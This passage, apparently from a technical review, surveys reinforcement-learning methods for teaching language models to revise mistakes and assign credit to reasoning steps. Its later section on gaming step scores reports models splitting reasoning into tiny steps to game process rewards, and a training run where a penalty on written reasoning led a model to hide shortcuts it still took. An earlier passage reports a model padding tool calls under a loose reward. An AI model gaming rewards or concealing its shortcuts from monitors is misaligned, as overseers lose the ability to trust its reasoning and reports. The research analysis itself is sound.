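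They also tested repair on faulty programs written by a different model, and Pair-SFT did almost as well as SCoRe, repairing 59.8% against 60.6%. But when the Pair-SFT model revised its own programs, accuracy fell by 1.8 points. A model can evidently be good at fixing other models' mistakes without being good at self-correction.

It is less clear how much each part of SCoRe contributes. Skipping the first stage lowered second-attempt accuracy on mathematics by 3.0 points (15 problems), and leaving out the bonus lowered it by 1.8 points (9 problems). Another training run could plausibly have changed these differences.

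One of their comparisons bears directly on whether outcome training harms revision. They trained a version of the model with ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts, then asked it to revise. Its accuracy went from 61.8% on the first attempt to 59.4% on the second, so revision still did net damage. But it lost only 12 problems, compared with 56 for the untrained model. Ordinary training hadn't taught the model to revise well, but it hadn't made the net effect of revising worse either. (The comparison doesn't separate repairs from breaks, so a fall in the repair rate could be hiding behind a larger fall in the break rate.)

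### Trial and error within one response

In *S²R*, the model decides within its response whether to revise. It solves the problem, writes a check of its solution and gives a verdict. The response ends if the verdict is "correct", and the model tries again if it is "incorrect".

The researchers first taught this format to three models of seven or eight billion parameters, using 3,100 to 4,600 supervised examples per model. Each example contained up to three wrong solutions, each followed by a check that rejected it, and then a correct solution. The wrong solutions came from the model being trained, and examples for harder problems included more of them. The researchers masked the wrong solutions out of the training objective, so the model learned to imitate the checks and the correct solution but not the mistakes.

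The method of checking also affected how many wrong answers the model caught. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B checked its first answers by solving the problem again, it accepted 91% of the right ones but rejected only 57% of the wrong ones. When it used other methods, such as working backwards from the answer, it accepted 83% of the right ones and rejected 68% of the wrong ones. The researchers chose these other methods for the examples because a model doesn't revise a wrong answer it has accepted.

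They then compared two kinds of reinforcement learning. The trajectory-level version gives +1 or −1 for the last solution and applies the resulting advantage to the whole response, including any wrong attempts. The step-level version scores each solution for correctness and each verdict for accuracy, and compares a step only with others that follow the same sequence of successes and failures. For example, it compares a second attempt that follows a wrong answer and an accurate verdict only with other second attempts that follow the same two results.

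Step-level and trajectory-level rewards both improved revision in Qwen2.5-Math-7B compared with supervised training alone. The model judged its answers more accurately, corrected a larger share of its wrong first answers, and changed a smaller share of its right ones to wrong ones. Step-level rewards improved the overall accuracy of these judgments more. Trajectory-level rewards more consistently improved error recall (the share of wrong answers that the model rejected) and the share of approved answers that were right, probably because these rewards are based on the final answer, which both measures directly affect.

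The trajectory-level version reinforced every wrong attempt in every above-average response, yet the model still got better at rejecting and replacing its wrong answers. This is evidence against the view that reinforcing wrong attempts ruins recovery. Trajectory-level training also did about as well as step-level training on final accuracy. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, trajectory-level and step-level training scored 62.4% and 62.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 44.1% and 44.2% for Qwen2-7B, and 40.3% and 38.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

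Error recall rose in *S²R*, while the share of errors flagged seemed to fall in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. This is because their outcome-trained models judged solutions in a separate test, and those judgments had never affected a reward. In *S²R*, a model that misses an error stops there and loses the reward. An outcome reward can therefore train detection if the model's verdict decides what happens next. *SVSR* (2026) reports the same changes in repair and break rates in models that also process images, again relative to a version with supervised training only.

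In all of these models, however, the habit of checking came from the supervised examples, not from reinforcement learning. The supervised examples also accounted for most of the accuracy gain in the two Qwen models, whereas nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's gain came from reinforcement learning. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 51.0% to 81.6% after supervised training and then to 84.4% after trajectory-level reinforcement learning. Some of the gain from supervised training probably came from learning to present answers in the expected format.

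### When a tool reports the error

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* provides the most direct test so far of whether training harms self-correction. The trained model corrected 41.4% of 191 failed tool calls, while the original model corrected 27.2% of the same calls, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

The comparison is also reasonably fair, because the researchers took 91 of the histories from the trained model's runs and 100 from the original's, so neither version faced only its own kind of mistake. In one case, the trained model removed an argument that the tool didn't support instead of sending it again. The main limitation is that the tool had already returned an error, so the test covers revising a mistake but not detecting one.

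A model can also recover from failed tool calls without seeing any recovery in its supervised examples. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of four to eight billion parameters to answer chemistry questions with software tools. The questions need about three calls on average, and later calls often use the results of earlier ones. The supervised examples contained only successful calls. The researchers then used GRPO to reward the models for matching a reference list of calls, with real tools running during training.

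In one example, the model had to convert a compound's identification number into a chemical formula string and then calculate two properties from it. It mistyped an argument's name, and the tool returned an error. The model repeated the call with the right name and continued. Without this correction, it couldn't have calculated either property.

Dariani and colleagues argue that the supervised examples cannot have taught this behaviour. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that GRPO taught it. The models had already had general instruction training and may well have been able to respond to a clear error message. One example also gives no repair rates to compare before and after GRPO. It does show that a model can still recover from mistakes after training on flawless demonstrations.

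### Creating chances to recover

Small models often don't recover from a mistake even when a tool returns an error. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* measures the recovery rate, the share of tasks with at least one failed call that the model still completes. On BFCL v4, a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, Qwen3-8B recovered about 20% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model from 2025, recovered more than 50% of the time. Qwen3-8B typically failed by getting stuck in a loop, sending one invalid call after another until the conversation broke down.

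Ordinary GRPO gave the model little opportunity to learn how to escape such a loop. The researchers split their training conversations into 630 single decisions, each with a reference tool call for comparison. The model made eight attempts at each decision and received a score for each attempt, but apparently never had to continue after a failed one. Training on a failed attempt made the bad call less likely but didn't show the model what to do after making one.

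Fission-GRPO also trains the model to retry after a failed call. After a normal update, it collects the failed calls, attaches an error message to each, and adds both to the original conversation to form a new prompt. The model then makes a new group of attempts from each prompt. Fission-GRPO compares these attempts only with one another and updates the weights as usual.

In the two-action example, this means restarting the model eight times from the failed program. The failed program is now part of the prompt, so the update doesn't reinforce it. The baseline is the average reward after that failure, which estimates the prefix value of 0.54 instead of the task-wide value of 0.3. If the model finds the fix one time in ten, eight restarts have a 57% chance of including it at least once, whereas ordinary training might reach that failure only once in a group.

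The newest failures go back into training first, which avoids the stale mistakes that hurt Pair-SFT. Performance dropped when the researchers ran these recovery updates too rarely.

Qwen3-8B completed 28.75% of the benchmark's tasks before training, 42.75% after ordinary GRPO and 46.75% after Fission-GRPO. Compared with ordinary GRPO, Fission-GRPO raised the recovery rate by 5.7 points, averaged over four types of task, and raised the share of tasks completed without any error by 1.75 points. Its gains over ordinary GRPO were similar for versions of the model with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. When the researchers gave both methods 432 updates, Fission-GRPO still led by five points, so extra training doesn't explain its advantage.

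The 14-point gain from ordinary GRPO is harder to interpret because it could come from fewer failed calls, better recovery or both. In one task the researchers describe, the model had moved a file and later needed to search it. The untrained model got stuck in a loop. The GRPO model reacted to the error, guessed a wrong location and then invented a parameter the tool didn't have. The Fission-GRPO model used a search tool to find the file. This suggests that ordinary GRPO changed how the model failed to recover, but it is only one task.

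Several other methods also train models on their failures. *Learning from Failures* (2026) reuses failed attempts as material for correction, where GRPO would only penalise them. *ReTerm* (2026) trains a command-line agent on a mixture of original tasks and recovery from its own errors. The agent's reward rose on both, and by more on recovery.

Making each fix smaller can help weaker models. In *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025) trained models to repair Python programs one edit at a time. The model could add, replace or delete a line, or replace a word, and after each edit the software ran the tests and displayed the result. To create demonstrations, the researchers damaged correct programs with one to five random changes and recorded the edits that undid them.

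They then used reinforcement learning on harder cases, which were faulty programs written by a language model, and gave a reward at every turn. Models of up to three billion parameters did better with this procedure than when they answered directly. Training them to reason in ordinary text did not produce this improvement. A one-line edit is much easier to find by sampling than a complete corrected program, and rewarding every turn lets a useful edit earn credit even if the program still fails.

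### Using the fix to improve the first attempt

Practice at revision can also be used to improve a model's first attempts. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model attempt a task, receive feedback, write a reflection on what to change and try again. The reflection gets the same reward as the second attempt, and reinforcement learning updates the model on both attempts and the reflection. They then train the model to produce the successful second attempts from the original task alone. CLEANER does something similar when it replaces a failed call with its fix.

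They tested the method on two grid puzzles, FrozenLake and Sokoban, without telling the model the rules, and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches. The table shows the average reward at the end of training. In the version without reflection, the model still got a second attempt, but saw only the record of its first attempt and a general instruction to do better.

| Model and task | Ordinary training | Full method | Without reflection |
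|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The largest gain was on Sokoban, where Qwen3-4B hardly ever found a solution for ordinary training to reinforce. A second attempt with feedback helped it find one. To keep computing power roughly equal, ordinary training used ten attempts per task and the new method used five at each stage.

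These scores measure improvement on first attempts, not self-correction, because the finished model is meant to work without feedback or reflection. Revision did help during training, since second attempts earned more reward than first attempts throughout. But Shi and colleagues don't test whether the trained model is better than the original at revising a given mistake.

The full method saves successful reflections and shows them to the model on later tasks, which can also carry errors forward. For Olmo-3-7B on Sokoban, turning this memory off raised the score from 0.20 to 0.24. Shi and colleagues suspect that the weaker model was saving inaccurate reflections and then relying on them.

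### How much the feedback reveals

A retry helps less if the model doesn't first identify what to change. Without reflection, Qwen3-4B did worse on FrozenLake than with ordinary training, even though it had a second attempt and access to the first.

The Fission-GRPO experiments separate the effect of retrying a failed call from the effect of the message the model receives about the failure. In one version, every failed call got the same message, which told the model to check its format, function name and parameters. With this message, Qwen3-8B reached 44.00%, only 1.25 points above ordinary GRPO. With specific messages, it reached 46.75%. Most of the improvement came from the specific messages, both for this model and for the smaller ones.

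Those messages are unusually helpful. For mistakes in the content of a call, another language model writes them after comparing the failed call with the correct one. The researchers instructed it not to reveal the answer, and human reviewers judged that 96 of 100 messages did not. But one example of an acceptable message is that a parameter called "status" expects the value "OPEN", which gives the model the exact value to write. A real tool might report only that the request was invalid. The model did improve on benchmarks with their own error messages, so the skill carried over to some extent.

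*ReGRPO* (2026) addresses the same problem by first training the model on supervised examples of how to diagnose and correct a failure. GRPO then rewards whole trajectories that include the diagnosis. This order makes sense if the original model rarely produces a useful diagnosis, because reinforcement learning would then have few to reinforce. *S²R* uses the same order.

### Making recovery pay

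Even when a model can correct a mistake, training has to reward it for trying. In the two-attempt mathematics experiments, leaving the answer unchanged earned more reward at first, so the model stopped revising. Rewarding recovery too generously causes a different problem, which Dariani and colleagues encountered with their chemistry tools. One of their rewards counted how many of the reference calls the model had made and ignored any others. Because extra calls carried no penalty, the model made 18.3 calls per question, when about three were needed, and used up its budget without answering 97% of the time.

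Their final reward penalizes extra calls. It divides twice the number of matching calls by the total number of calls in the model's list and the reference list, then rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. When the reference list has three calls, a model that makes only those three gets a reward of 1. If it gets one call wrong, then fixes it and completes the chain, three of its four calls match, and the reward is $2 \times \tfrac{6}{7} - 1$, or about 0.71. If it gives up after the failed call, the reward is −1. Fixing the mistake therefore raises the reward by 1.71, and avoiding it adds another 0.29. With this reward, the model averaged 3.06 calls per question and always finished within its budget.

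## Giving separate credit to separate steps

Most of the rewards described so far apply to a whole attempt or, as in CoFiRe, to a whole stage of an attempt. In the coding example, such rewards give the three faulty programs and the fix that follows them the same advantage. To treat them differently, a trainer needs a score for each step. It can get these scores by restarting the model partway through an attempt, by looking for the first error, or by having a network rate the steps.

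### Measuring a step by restarting after it

The most direct way to value a step is to cut the trajectory just after it, let the model finish from there many times, and measure the share of completions that succeed. This share estimates the prefix value. The step's credit is the prefix value after the step minus the prefix value before it.

Suppose we do this for the successful trajectory in the coding example, with 20 continuations from each point:

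| Point in the trajectory | Successes out of 20 | Prefix value | Credit for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any code | 10 | 0.50 | |
| After the first faulty program | 6 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| After the second copy | 5 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| After the third copy | 4 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| After the fix | 19 | 0.95 | +0.75 |
| After the tests pass | | 1.00 | +0.05 |

The chance of success drops most at the first faulty program, so that is where the attempt went wrong. The credits add up to +0.50, which is the final reward of 1 minus the 0.50 chance of success at the start. Before scaling, GRPO would give +0.50 to every token. With prefix values, the three faulty programs get negative credit even though the attempt succeeded, and the fix gets more credit than it would under GRPO. Prefix values can therefore discourage a mistake without reducing the model's practice at repairing it, whereas filtering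 and cleaning reduce that practice.

These methods reduce the noise but don't change what training reinforces on average. An invalid step that usually leads to the right answer still gets positive credit.

The estimates also take a lot of compute. With 20 continuations per point, the measured drop of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.15. For a drop of 0.05 to be two standard errors from zero, we would need about 600 continuations per point. VinePPO, a method from 2024, restarts the model after every reasoning step. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) note in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* that this works on short problems but would take too much compute on the long reasoning that current models write.

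### One restart near the end

Their alternative, which uses less compute, cuts each trajectory once, after 90% of its reasoning. The model writes eight continuations from that point, and their average reward replaces the original reward. The trainer then calculates GRPO advantages as usual.

To find out how often a correct answer depends on luck in the last tenth of the reasoning, Qian and colleagues ran the same procedure on trajectories from two 30-billion-parameter models. When a short trajectory had correctly solved a hard problem, continuations from its first 90% were right only 74% of the time on average. Longer correct trajectories were more reliable.

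The researchers conclude that rewarding such a trajectory means training on low-quality text. I don't think that follows from the 74% alone, since a prefix value of 0.74 is excellent on a problem the model solves 30% of the time. The figure does show that a reward of 1 overstates how good the first 90% of the trajectory was.

A lucky guess now tends to lose credit. If only two of the eight continuations succeed, the reward is 0.25, and in a group with a mean of 0.5 the advantage is negative even though the original answer was right. But a mistake that the model has already repaired keeps its credit. In the coding example, nearly every continuation succeeds once the bug is fixed, so all three faulty programs still get a positive advantage.

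The last tenth of the original trajectory does not affect the new reward, so on average the update teaches the model nothing about how to finish. The method partly compensates for this by replacing any trajectory that has a wrong answer but a positive advantage with one of its correct continuations.

They also limit each continuation to a tenth of the original reasoning length plus 1,000 tokens for mathematics or 4,000 for code. A model that notices a serious mistake late and needs to start again could run out of tokens, and the prefix would then score badly. This limit could discourage long repairs, although the experiments don't test for that.

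The table shows percentage accuracy after training on DAPO-Math.

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano, before | 90.0 | 88.3 | 89.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, GRPO | 91.7 | 89.2 | 91.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, double-rollout | 92.1 | 93.8 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, before | 92.5 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, GRPO | 93.3 | 88.5 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, double-rollout | 93.3 | 90.8 | 90.0 |

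The method roughly doubles the computation needed to generate attempts. Extra sampling alone doesn't explain the gains, because GRPO with 128 attempts per problem instead of 16 did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO on average. However, the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on these same tests, which inflates every method's scores. Also, 3.9 points on one year's AIME is little more than one problem.

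Cutting at 50% or 75% worked nearly as well as cutting at 90%, but cutting at 25% or earlier left the model worse than it was before training. Continuations from an early cut therefore mostly reflect how hard the problem is, and GRPO's scaling then magnifies chance differences between attempts.

### Restarting before a mistake

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) restarts only from failed attempts. In Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the model writes its reasoning as separate thoughts. When an attempt fails, the software prompts the model to review these thoughts and pick out the first wrong one. The model then makes four new attempts from just before that thought. GRPO compares these four only with each other, and a mask excludes their shared opening from the update. Four ordinary attempts at the same problem form a second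 group. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) does the same but picks the restart point at random.

Fission-GRPO, described earlier, restarts after a failed tool call, so the model practises repairing it, whereas SRPO restarts before the mistake, so the model practises avoiding it.

Samanta and colleagues also calculate how much choosing good restart points helps. They call a point improvable if some action there beats the model's average by at least a threshold $\tau$. If a share $p$ of the points that the model reaches are improvable, restarting only from those multiplies the number of samples their guarantee requires by $p^2$ and the guaranteed improvement per update by $1/(2p)$. With $p = 0.1$, that means a hundredth of the samples and five times the guaranteed improvement. The proof assumes that improvable points can be recognised perfectly, which a model judging its own work cannot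 do.

Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B were trained on 400 olympiad problems and tested on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best result on seven benchmarks with Qwen and six with OLMo, while RRPO did about as well as GRPO. The choice of restart point therefore seems to matter more than restarting itself.

Neither method raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on olympiad problems, although these resembled the training problems. The model scored 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% after SRPO. On commonsense questions it scored 66.1% after GRPO and 80.6% after SRPO, but the standard deviation over GRPO's three runs was 16.7 points, so some of SRPO's lead may come from avoiding an occasional bad run. SRPO's advantage was clearer in programming, where OLMo-3-7B reached the same pass rates two to three times faster with SRPO than with GRPO, as measured on held-out tests for the training problems.

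The model was only moderately good at finding its mistakes. In the programming runs, about half of the restart points it chose came at or before the step that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, identified as the failure. From those points, at least one of the four new attempts succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the restart came too late and left the error in place.

### Rewarding the steps before the first error

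Ordinary GRPO penalises every step of a failed attempt, even though many of those steps may be correct. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 failed attempts from training and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average, this good prefix made up 34% of the reasoning.

Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), uses a process reward model to find the first error. The model gives each step a score, and the first step to score below 0.8 counts as the error. The advantage is then

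$$A = \begin{cases} 1 - m & \text{for every token of a correct attempt} \\ \alpha - m & \text{for the good prefix of a failed attempt} \\ -m & \text{for the rest of a failed attempt} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $m$ is the average reward per token of each attempt, averaged over the group.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and the first 34% of each failure is sound. Then $m$ is about 0.38. Successful attempts get an advantage of +0.62, sound prefixes get +0.12, and everything from the first error onwards gets −0.38. If all eight attempts fail, sound prefixes get +0.33 and the rest gets −0.17, whereas GRPO would give no learning signal. If four succeed, $m$ rises to about 0.59 and sound prefixes get a slightly negative advantage. For instruction-tuned models, the researchers recommend raising these negative advantages to zero.

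Three Qwen3 models trained on competition mathematics had higher average accuracy over eight benchmarks with VPPO than with GRPO. The scores were 35.4% against 33.7% for the 4-billion-parameter base model, 38.0% against 36.6% for the 8-billion-parameter one, and 44.8% against 42.9% for an instruction-tuned model. Running the process reward model made each training step take only about 1.1 times as long.

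### When the model can't find a better step

Saving a good prefix helps only if the model can continue from it. As evidence that it can, Liu and colleagues report that on 8 of 30 AIME problems, the model failed all 32 attempts from the start but succeeded at least once from a good prefix. However, they sampled 32 continuations from every good prefix, so one problem could get about a thousand attempts from prefixes, compared with 32 from the start.

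Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, made a fairer comparison using 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row. They gave the model its failed solution along with a reference solution, and asked it to find its first error and write a single corrected step. They then sampled 32 continuations per problem from several starting points:

| Starting point | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
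|---|---|---|
| The beginning | 0.0984% | 40 |
| Just before the error | 0.0726% | 31 |
| Just after the error | 0.0713% | 29 |
| After a correction written without the reference | 0.171% | 47 |
| After a correction written with the reference | 1.56% | 80 |

On these problems, restarting from before the error was no better than starting from the beginning, because the model almost never found the right next step by itself. The error also lowered the prefix value by only 0.0013 percentage points, so no practical number of restarts could have located it. A wrong step measurably lowers the prefix value only if the model had a reasonable chance of succeeding without it.

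Intervention Training (InT) teaches the model these corrections through supervised examples. If step $k$ was the first error and $\tilde{y}_k$ is its replacement, training raises

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_{<k} \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

where $y_{<k}$ stands for the steps before the error. The examples stop after the corrected step. When the researchers also included the rest of a successful solution, the model solved far fewer problems, which they attribute to less exploration. They used only corrections that had led to at least one success, which left 1,076 problems, and then ran ordinary GRPO for 400 steps.

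Accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, rose from 11.7% to 25.6% with InT. But GRPO without the corrections reached 23.5%, so most of the gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning. Across the four test sets, InT averaged 34.9% and GRPO alone averaged 32.0%. The difference was much larger on the hard training problems, where the average reward was 28.8% with InT and 13.5% without it.

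### What this does for mistakes in successful attempts

SRPO, VPPO and InT all start from failed attempts. They mainly avoid penalising good steps that GRPO would have penalised. When a successful attempt contains a mistake, all three still reinforce the mistake along with the rest of the attempt.

VPPO can discourage such mistakes indirectly, by raising the average reward for sound alternatives. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a sound step leads to the right answer 80% of the time and an invalid shortcut 90% of the time. Outcome rewards favour the shortcut. Under VPPO, the sound step also earns 0.5 in the 20% of attempts that fail later, so its average reward is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, the same as the shortcut's. This works only if the process reward model classifies the shortcut as invalid.

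Applying VPPO's rule to successful attempts would not solve the problem either. The rule treats everything after the first error as bad, so in the coding example it would penalise the fix along with the second and third copies of the bug. This already happens in failed attempts. If the model makes a mistake, repairs it and then fails for another reason, the repair gets a negative advantage.

InT affects successful attempts only through what the model learns before GRPO begins. A model that has learned to write the corrected step makes the mistake less often, so fewer of its successful attempts contain the mistake. As with CLEANER, the supervised examples never include the mistake, so the model gets no practice at noticing mistakes from them.

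### Scoring every step

A process reward model can score the steps of successful and failed attempts alike. Developers train these models on human judgements or on the results of many restarts, so that a single network replaces the repeated sampling. That moves the cost without removing it. According to Yang and colleagues, one series of process reward models for mathematics needed about three million sampled trajectories. (Sullivan and Koller's result, that GRPO already acts like a process reward model, covers only the openings that attempts share.)

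The trainer also has to turn the step scores into a reward. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, describe two common choices for a solution with step scores $r_1, \dots, r_S$:

$$R = \min_j r_j \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = \prod_j r_j$$

Using the minimum or the product of the step scores as the reward penalises a mistake equally whether or not the model later fixes it. If one step scores 0.1, the reward can't exceed 0.1, no matter what follows. The product also penalises length, because ten steps scoring 0.95 each give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36. Training on either reward therefore discourages mistakes but gives the model little incentive to correct them.

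A judge's errors matter more on hard problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that the product of the step scores agreed reasonably well with correctness on MATH-500, but was low for many correct solutions on DAPO-Math. When they optimised such a reward directly, the process reward model's scores rose but accuracy stayed flat. In the VPPO experiments, adding the average step score to the outcome reward gave lower accuracy than plain GRPO for all three models.

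*VeriGate* therefore uses step scores only when every attempt in a group fails. Each step gets the sum of its own score and all later ones, $c_j = \sum_{k \ge j} r_k$. The trainer then subtracts the group's mean from this sum and divides by the group's standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy improved by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

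They prove that a model gains nothing by shifting or rescaling all the summed scores for a problem. But it could still gain by adding steps, because an attempt with more steps would have larger sums. Summing can also favor earlier steps. If every step in a group of four-step attempts scores 0.9, the sums are 3.6, 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9, so the first two steps get positive advantages and the last two get negative ones, although the judge rated them equally. The method also uses ordinary GRPO whenever at least one attempt succeeds and another fails, so it never gives separate credit to a mistake in a successful attempt.

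Some methods for agents have the model judge its own steps instead. *My FAULT* (2026) uses the model's diagnosis of a failed run to divide the penalty among the steps. In one example, about 82% of the penalty fell on the step the model judged decisive and 18% on a later return to the same problem. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model cites the turns that mattered, and the trainer reduces the credit for the other turns or penalises them.

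### Weighting tokens by their influence

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, need no judge, because they measure how much each token influences the model's own answer. They replace token $t$ with a blank and calculate how far the model's probabilities for its final answer move:

$$I_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(P \,\|\, P^{(t)}\big)$$

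$P$ is the distribution over answers with the full reasoning, and $P^{(t)}$ is the distribution with token $t$ blanked out. The method rescales these scores and turns them into weights $w_t$, which are larger for tokens with more influence. Each token's advantage becomes $A_t = w_t A$. The weights add up to the number of tokens, so the total advantage over the trajectory stays the same.

This version, OAR-P, needs one extra pass through the network for every token. Another version, OAR-G, needs less computation. It adds a little noise to the network's representations of all the tokens and estimates every token's influence from a single backward pass.

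Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.3 on five mathematics benchmarks with GRPO, 53.2 with OAR-G and 53.7 with OAR-P. Random weights gave 51.1, so uneven weighting alone doesn't help. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 57.3 to 59.5 with OAR-P, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by a similar amount.

Since the weights are never negative, the advantage keeps its sign, and training can never penalise a wrong step in a successful attempt. The weights only change how strongly training reinforces the step. If the model has repaired a mistake and its answer no longer depends on it, the mistake gets little weight, which is an improvement on GRPO. But if the answer depends on the mistake, the mistake gets extra weight. In the counting example with two errors that cancel, OAR would probably reinforce both errors more strongly than GRPO does.

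### When models game the step scores

The first version of VPPO rewarded the whole good prefix, and the model learned to split its reasoning into many tiny steps. If a long step contains an error, splitting it into short ones moves most of its text into steps that count as correct. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by withholding the reward from the last part of the prefix. In the FAPO experiments, a similar reward led the model to write down only the steps it was confident about.

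A penalty on written steps can also hide a behaviour without stopping it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

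*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details of the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Solutions with signs of a shortcut became 26% more common during training, so the penalty changed what the model wrote without making it more honest in its work. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

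The penalty was for shortcuts, and one small run can't show how often penalties for reasoning errors would have the same effect. But a judge that penalises mistakes could train a model to leave out both its mistakes and remarks such as "that's wrong, let me try again", which draw attention to them. Penalties on tool calls carry less of this risk, because the interpreter records a failed program whether or not the model mentions it.

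### Accuracy and self-correction

The main results for all these methods are accuracy scores, which combine first attempts and repairs. Samanta and colleagues compare SRPO with SCoRe, a method designed for self-correction, but on final accuracy rather than repair and break rates.

Their figures of 28.7% and 16.3% come closer. They call both "correction rates", but only the second involves much correction. When the restart point comes before the error, the software has already removed the mistake and the model just has to solve the rest. When the restart comes too late, the mistake is still in the context, and the model has to work around it or repair it. The 16.3% success rate over four attempts suggests that the model could sometimes do so. Samanta and colleagues measured this only in the trained model, so we can't tell from the figure whether training had made it better or worse at this.

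SRPO also depends on the model detecting its mistakes, but doesn't train this directly. The update covers the new attempts but not the model's answer about where it went wrong, which the model gives knowing that the attempt failed. In *Self-Credit*, the trained models were better at citing the important turns than models trained with a rival method, which is some evidence that a model's judgement of its own steps can improve. However, picking out useful searches after a run is over is a different skill from noticing a mistake in time to fix it.
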